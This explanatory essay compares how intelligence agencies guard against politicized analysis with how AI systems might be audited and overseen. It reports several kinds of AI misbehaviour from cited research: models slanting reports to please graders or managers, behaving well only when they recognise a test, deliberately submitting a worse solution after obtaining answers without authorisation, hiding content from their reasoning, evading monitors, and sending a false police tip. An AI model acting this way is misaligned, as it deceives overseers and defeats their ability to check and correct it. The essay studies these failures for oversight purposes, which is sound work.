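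The trend was similar on average across 14 coding evaluations, with conflicts over trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks. The model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

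These o3 copies had no safety training, and the public never used them. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The experiment still resembles an AI system reporting to an overseer, because the model could not both report honestly and score well.

The study also suggests a danger in the table of tests, although this is an inference and not one of the study's findings. A developer who used the citation test as a grader during training might get a system that cites perfectly because it has learned that citations are checked. Its omissions, which the grader did not score, could get worse. Analysts who write for the grading scale do something similar. Auditors should therefore keep some tests out of training and change them often.

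### When the system recognises the test

A request that repeats a familiar file and ends with a hint about what the manager hopes to hear looks like a test. A system that recognises the test can give the neutral answer and still slant its real reports. Højmark and colleagues publish examples of models reasoning this way. One model decided to side with users because graders would reward that, and another thought the grader's stated preference was a trap. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that models can reason this way but not how often they do.

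Suppose the hospital's agent slants its estimates by 15 points whenever it believes the request is real, and recognises 80% of test runs. The auditor would measure an average gap of

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 3 points

and might pass the system, while the manager continued to get the full 15. A better system at recognising tests would look more honest.

A system can also disguise its performance. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Accuracy scores would not have revealed what it had done.

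One response is to make the test look like ordinary work, with the manager's hopes mentioned only in an old email thread and the evidence drawn from a real project. Another is to change the system's beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, so that nothing in the request reveals that it is a test. A hospital has no access to the model's training, so the developer would have to do this or give an outside auditor access.

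A third option, again an inference, is to experiment on real reports. The hospital group could have software remove every sign of the manager's preference from a random half of genuine requests before the agent sees them, then compare the average estimates in the two halves. The agent would have no artificial test to recognise, but real projects differ much more than repeated runs of a single case. If estimates typically varied by 25 points from project to project, the group would need about 390 reports in each half to have a good chance of detecting a five-point slant. A hospital group that replaces its records system once a decade would never collect that many, though a large software company might do so in a week.

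## Whether complaint channels and independent review could work for AI systems

An AI system that recognises tests can pass all of them and still slant its real reports. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, since graders can give a slanted paper full marks. They try to catch what graders miss through reviewers from another office, complaints from colleagues, and a yearly survey that reaches people who kept quiet. These checks only work if somebody knows about the slant and is willing to report it, and it is less obvious who that would be with an AI system.

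Whether complaint channels and independent review could work depends on where the slant comes from. The hospital group's agent might leave out the 212 warnings because its training rewarded reports that managers liked. In that case, nobody ordered the omission, and perhaps nobody knows about it. Or the company that sells the agent might lose money whenever a customer postpones a move, and so give the agent a standing instruction to describe every move as low-risk. This second case is much closer to politicization from above. It also has human witnesses, because people requested and wrote the instruction, and a few colleagues probably saw it.

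Deliberately slanting a model is easier than pressuring analysts to slant an assessment. When Joe Kent wanted a different assessment of Venezuela, he had to ask people who could refuse, and they kept their main judgment. A developer doesn't need the model's agreement, and one change can affect every copy. An investigator with access to a written instruction can read it, but a slant from training is harder to find because the evidence is spread across the training data and the grading rules.

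### Reviewers who don't work for the developer

ODNI's reviewers are not allowed to help produce the reports they review, so they have no stake in those reports looking good. The nearest equivalent for AI is an evaluator the developer does not employ. A second AI model could do much of the reading, but someone other than the developer would have to choose and instruct it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, already tests leading models before release. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divided oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. ODNI's graders do something like the auditing, and the ombuds does something like the incident investigation.

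A recent case shows what an outside reviewer can add. Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers try not to grade this text during training, because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn to hide it and act on it anyway. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed OpenAI's investigation. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This estimate is more useful than a company's own reassurance, although the reviewer mainly checked OpenAI's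 arguments rather than repeating its work.

Most outsiders see much less. According to a table in *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. An auditor at the hospital group who gets a summary cannot tell what it omits, and the manager has the same problem with the agent's report.

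Developers have real reasons for this. Competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning, which also sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, suggest giving it only to qualified third parties. They propose that developers regularly disclose five things, each of which answers a question about whether reading the reasoning still works:

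| Question | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Does the model still need written reasoning for hard problems? | Raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| Can people read it? | A score for how easily a person can follow it |
| Does it match how the model reached its answer? | Results from a range of tests for mismatches |
| Does a monitor catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
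| Does it help to read the reasoning as well as watching the actions? | The difference in the monitor's performance |

The first disclosure matters most, because outsiders cannot check the other four without the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none had made all five disclosures, but that each had been made by at least one company. They want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat the comparison with deeper access. Outsiders can already run some of the tests, because OpenAI released most of its monitoring data sets in April 2026, as *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

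Evaluators inside a company would see more than outside evaluators, but the company could end their access. They would be in much the same position as an ombuds who investigates their own boss. A contract could reduce the problem by fixing the length of their stay and letting them publish without the company's approval.

They would also need someone to act on what they found. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its reasoning. The disclosure drew a lot of criticism, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

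### Whether a model can be a witness

An ombuds's inquiry usually starts with a witness, so the hospital's auditor might ask the agent whether it left anything out to please the manager. The agent has no career to protect, but training may have taught it which answers score well, and the experiments with o3 showed how strongly that can shape behaviour. A fresh copy of the agent also has no memory of writing the report, so it would have to read the file and guess at the motive, as an outsider would.

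Asking the agent whether it slanted a report could still be useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 reports are slanted, and that the agent admits to slanting 30 of those but also wrongly confesses to slanting 45 of the 900 honest ones. Then 30 of the 75 confessions are true, so a confession raises the chance that a report is slanted from 10% to 40%, which is easily enough to justify investigating it. A denial only lowers the chance to about 8%, because 70 of the 925 denials are false. The auditor should therefore use the agent's answers to decide which reports to investigate, but should never clear a report because the agent denies slanting it.

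Written reasoning is better evidence because the model produces it while working, before anyone asks about a slant. It is a bit like the emails that let Zulauf go further than ODNI's graders in 2020. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The company also believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, in 2026, had the monitor been running.

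In March 2026 there was still a good argument for trusting a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at shaping their reasoning on request, and a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a reader.

That argument is now much weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student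 about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. If the hospital's agent can reason that much without writing it down, it could decide to leave out 212 warnings without writing anything about it.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models given explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Monitoring actions alone cannot fully replace reading the reasoning. In simulated tests, recent models evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier models had.

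In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control their reasoning on request. Models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes of architecture helped too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Wang and colleagues rightly call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its reasoning may never do so. But developers will keep using these methods because they make models more capable, so Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

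Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

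Suppose the hospital's agent recommends going ahead half the time. Before reading the agent's reasoning, an auditor has 1 bit of uncertainty about the recommendation. If the reasoning lets the auditor predict the recommendation correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information. Bakker and Anwar tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and it helped with all three. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to fool one.

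The method can miss slant in a report. The statement "The rehearsal finished, so the move is safe" would perfectly predict the agent's recommendation but omit that the manager's wishes had decided it.

An auditor should therefore treat a line in the reasoning such as "she wants Saturday, so leave out the warnings" as strong evidence of a slant. The absence of such lines is only weak evidence of honesty, and it will probably get weaker.

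### A confidential channel

The ombuds offers confidentiality because analysts fear for their careers. A model has no career, but its developer can retrain or replace it, and usually runs the computers on which it would make the complaint. A model probably could not report its developer confidentially through a channel the developer operates. The hospital group could run its own channel for the agent's complaints about instructions, but the vendor could instruct or train the agent not to use it.

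Copies of a model are also poor substitutes for colleagues, because an agency relies on at least one person in the office being stubborn enough to report a problem. Suppose 20 analysts know about a slanted paper and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose 20 copies of a model know about it, and there is a 5% chance that their shared training made them willing to report. If the copies all behave alike, the chance of a report is still 5%, however many copies there are.

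Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, a model may escalate concerns through a channel that someone with the authority has opened to it. Some models working inside the company have such a channel. For now, Anthropic wants models to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders, partly because it doesn't think their judgment is good enough.

That caution looks justified. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents with AI agents that year, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Even if a model wrongly reported only one in 10,000 tasks, at a million tasks a day it would send 100 false complaints daily, and the office receiving them would soon stop reading them. A model's complaint should go first to a person who can check the file and who does not report to whoever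 gave the instruction in question.

People are the better witnesses to a slant the developer ordered. An engineer at the vendor who sees the "low-risk" instruction knows what it is for, can keep a copy, and may object to it. The engineer could also lose their job, so confidentiality and protection from reprisal make as much sense here as at the CIA.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports, whereas ICD 203 sets no deadline for an agency's complaint procedure. The Act also bars retaliation against those staff for going to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. But it covers only employees who work on critical safety risks, and only reports of catastrophic danger or of breaches of the Act. An engineer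 who reported a misleading instruction in hospital software would probably have to rely on other laws.

### A survey and a list of disputed reports

ODNI's survey works because many people each know something different. Asking 1,000 copies of a model the same questions would mostly measure one model 1,000 times. It could show whether a new version answers differently from the old one, but the developer could train the model to give particular answers.

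A developer, or preferably an outsider, could survey the developer's engineers about whether anyone had told them to make a model favour a conclusion, and whether they had reported it. The survey could also ask customers' staff how often they corrected the agent's reports and in which direction. If 90 of 100 corrections made the reports gloomier, the hospital group would have a reason to investigate, even if nobody suspected that the reports had been slanted on purpose.

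The 2025 intelligence law offers a template. It made ODNI's survey compulsory and required five agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, to run their own for two years. The agency surveys must ask about bias and politicization, which kinds of product seem most prone to them, and whether respondents took their concerns to an ombuds. The law does not require a question about AI, but agencies could easily add one, such as whether anyone had changed an AI tool's instructions to get a preferred answer.

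A list of disputed products is probably the easiest part of the IC's system to copy. The IC's list depends on analysts complaining, but an AI system can log every report automatically, along with the evidence, the instructions and the model version, so an auditor could rerun a disputed report years later. The list should also record how each dispute ended, which the law does not require for intelligence products. Someone other than the vendor should hold the list, because the vendor could delete entries to hide a pattern of disputes.

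### What US law says about AI in the agencies

Section 6602 of the 2025 law gives each agency a chief AI officer and requires the agency's head to track how well its AI performs, including its fairness, transparency and trustworthiness. Under section 6603, the IC's chief AI officer, or another officer the DNI chooses, must set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk. The section gives translation and recognising objects in images as examples and doesn't mention slanted analysis, although the standards could cover it. The officer who sets them answers to the DNI, as ODNI's graders do.

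Section 6603 also states that its new provisions on policies and testing do not authorise an intelligence officer or employee to tell a current or would-be vendor to "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". An official therefore can't cite those provisions as authority for such a demand, but the clause doesn't forbid the demand itself, so the official could look for authority elsewhere. It doesn't cover White House staff, or agencies that change the instructions on their own copy of a model. It sets no penalty and doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

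An engineer who receives such a request could still use the clause to ask what authority the official has. The official might reply that the model is biased and the change would correct it. Leaders have made the same argument about analysts, and the law has no test for telling a correction from a slant.

Section 6602 also requires agencies to adopt policies that promote sharing commonly used AI systems, including the models themselves. Sharing saves money but weakens the protection of having separate agencies. If five agencies drafted their assessments with one shared model, a single change to that model could slant all five, and their agreement would look like corroboration.

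The bills for 2027 would require more record-keeping and more reporting to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the DNI to tell the intelligence committees about novel uses of AI, and what testing they still need, before agencies adopt them. Intelligence that could inform lethal strikes would carry a label naming any AI system used and describing what it did. The National Intelligence Council would study how and where in the process leading models could introduce bias or errors into such intelligence.

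The bill would also have the DNI consider rules for logging what AI agents do, but its definition of an agent leaves out systems that only produce information or advice for a person. The definition would cover an AI that moves files but not one that only drafts an item for the President's Daily Brief. The main AI provisions add no new clause on viewpoint, and the 2025 clause would not extend to the new policies on agents.

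Two other sections could matter more for politicization. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 603 would write ICD 203 into law, which would make it harder for a DNI to weaken the standards alone. Whistleblowers who want to go directly to the intelligence committees must first get directions on how to do so securely, and section 306 would let them go ahead if the directions did not arrive within seven days. An analyst who found that an official had slanted an agency's model could use that route, but a vendor's engineer might not count as an agency employee.

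The House committee's bill would write the position of IC chief AI officer into law as the DNI's main adviser on AI, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The officer would still work for the DNI and so would not be an independent reviewer. The bill would also give the IC's inspector general law enforcement powers, which Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, argues would help the office preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. Preserving evidence quickly is especially important with AI because an agency or vendor can overwrite a system's instructions in seconds, and without a saved copy an investigator may be unable to reproduce a slanted report.
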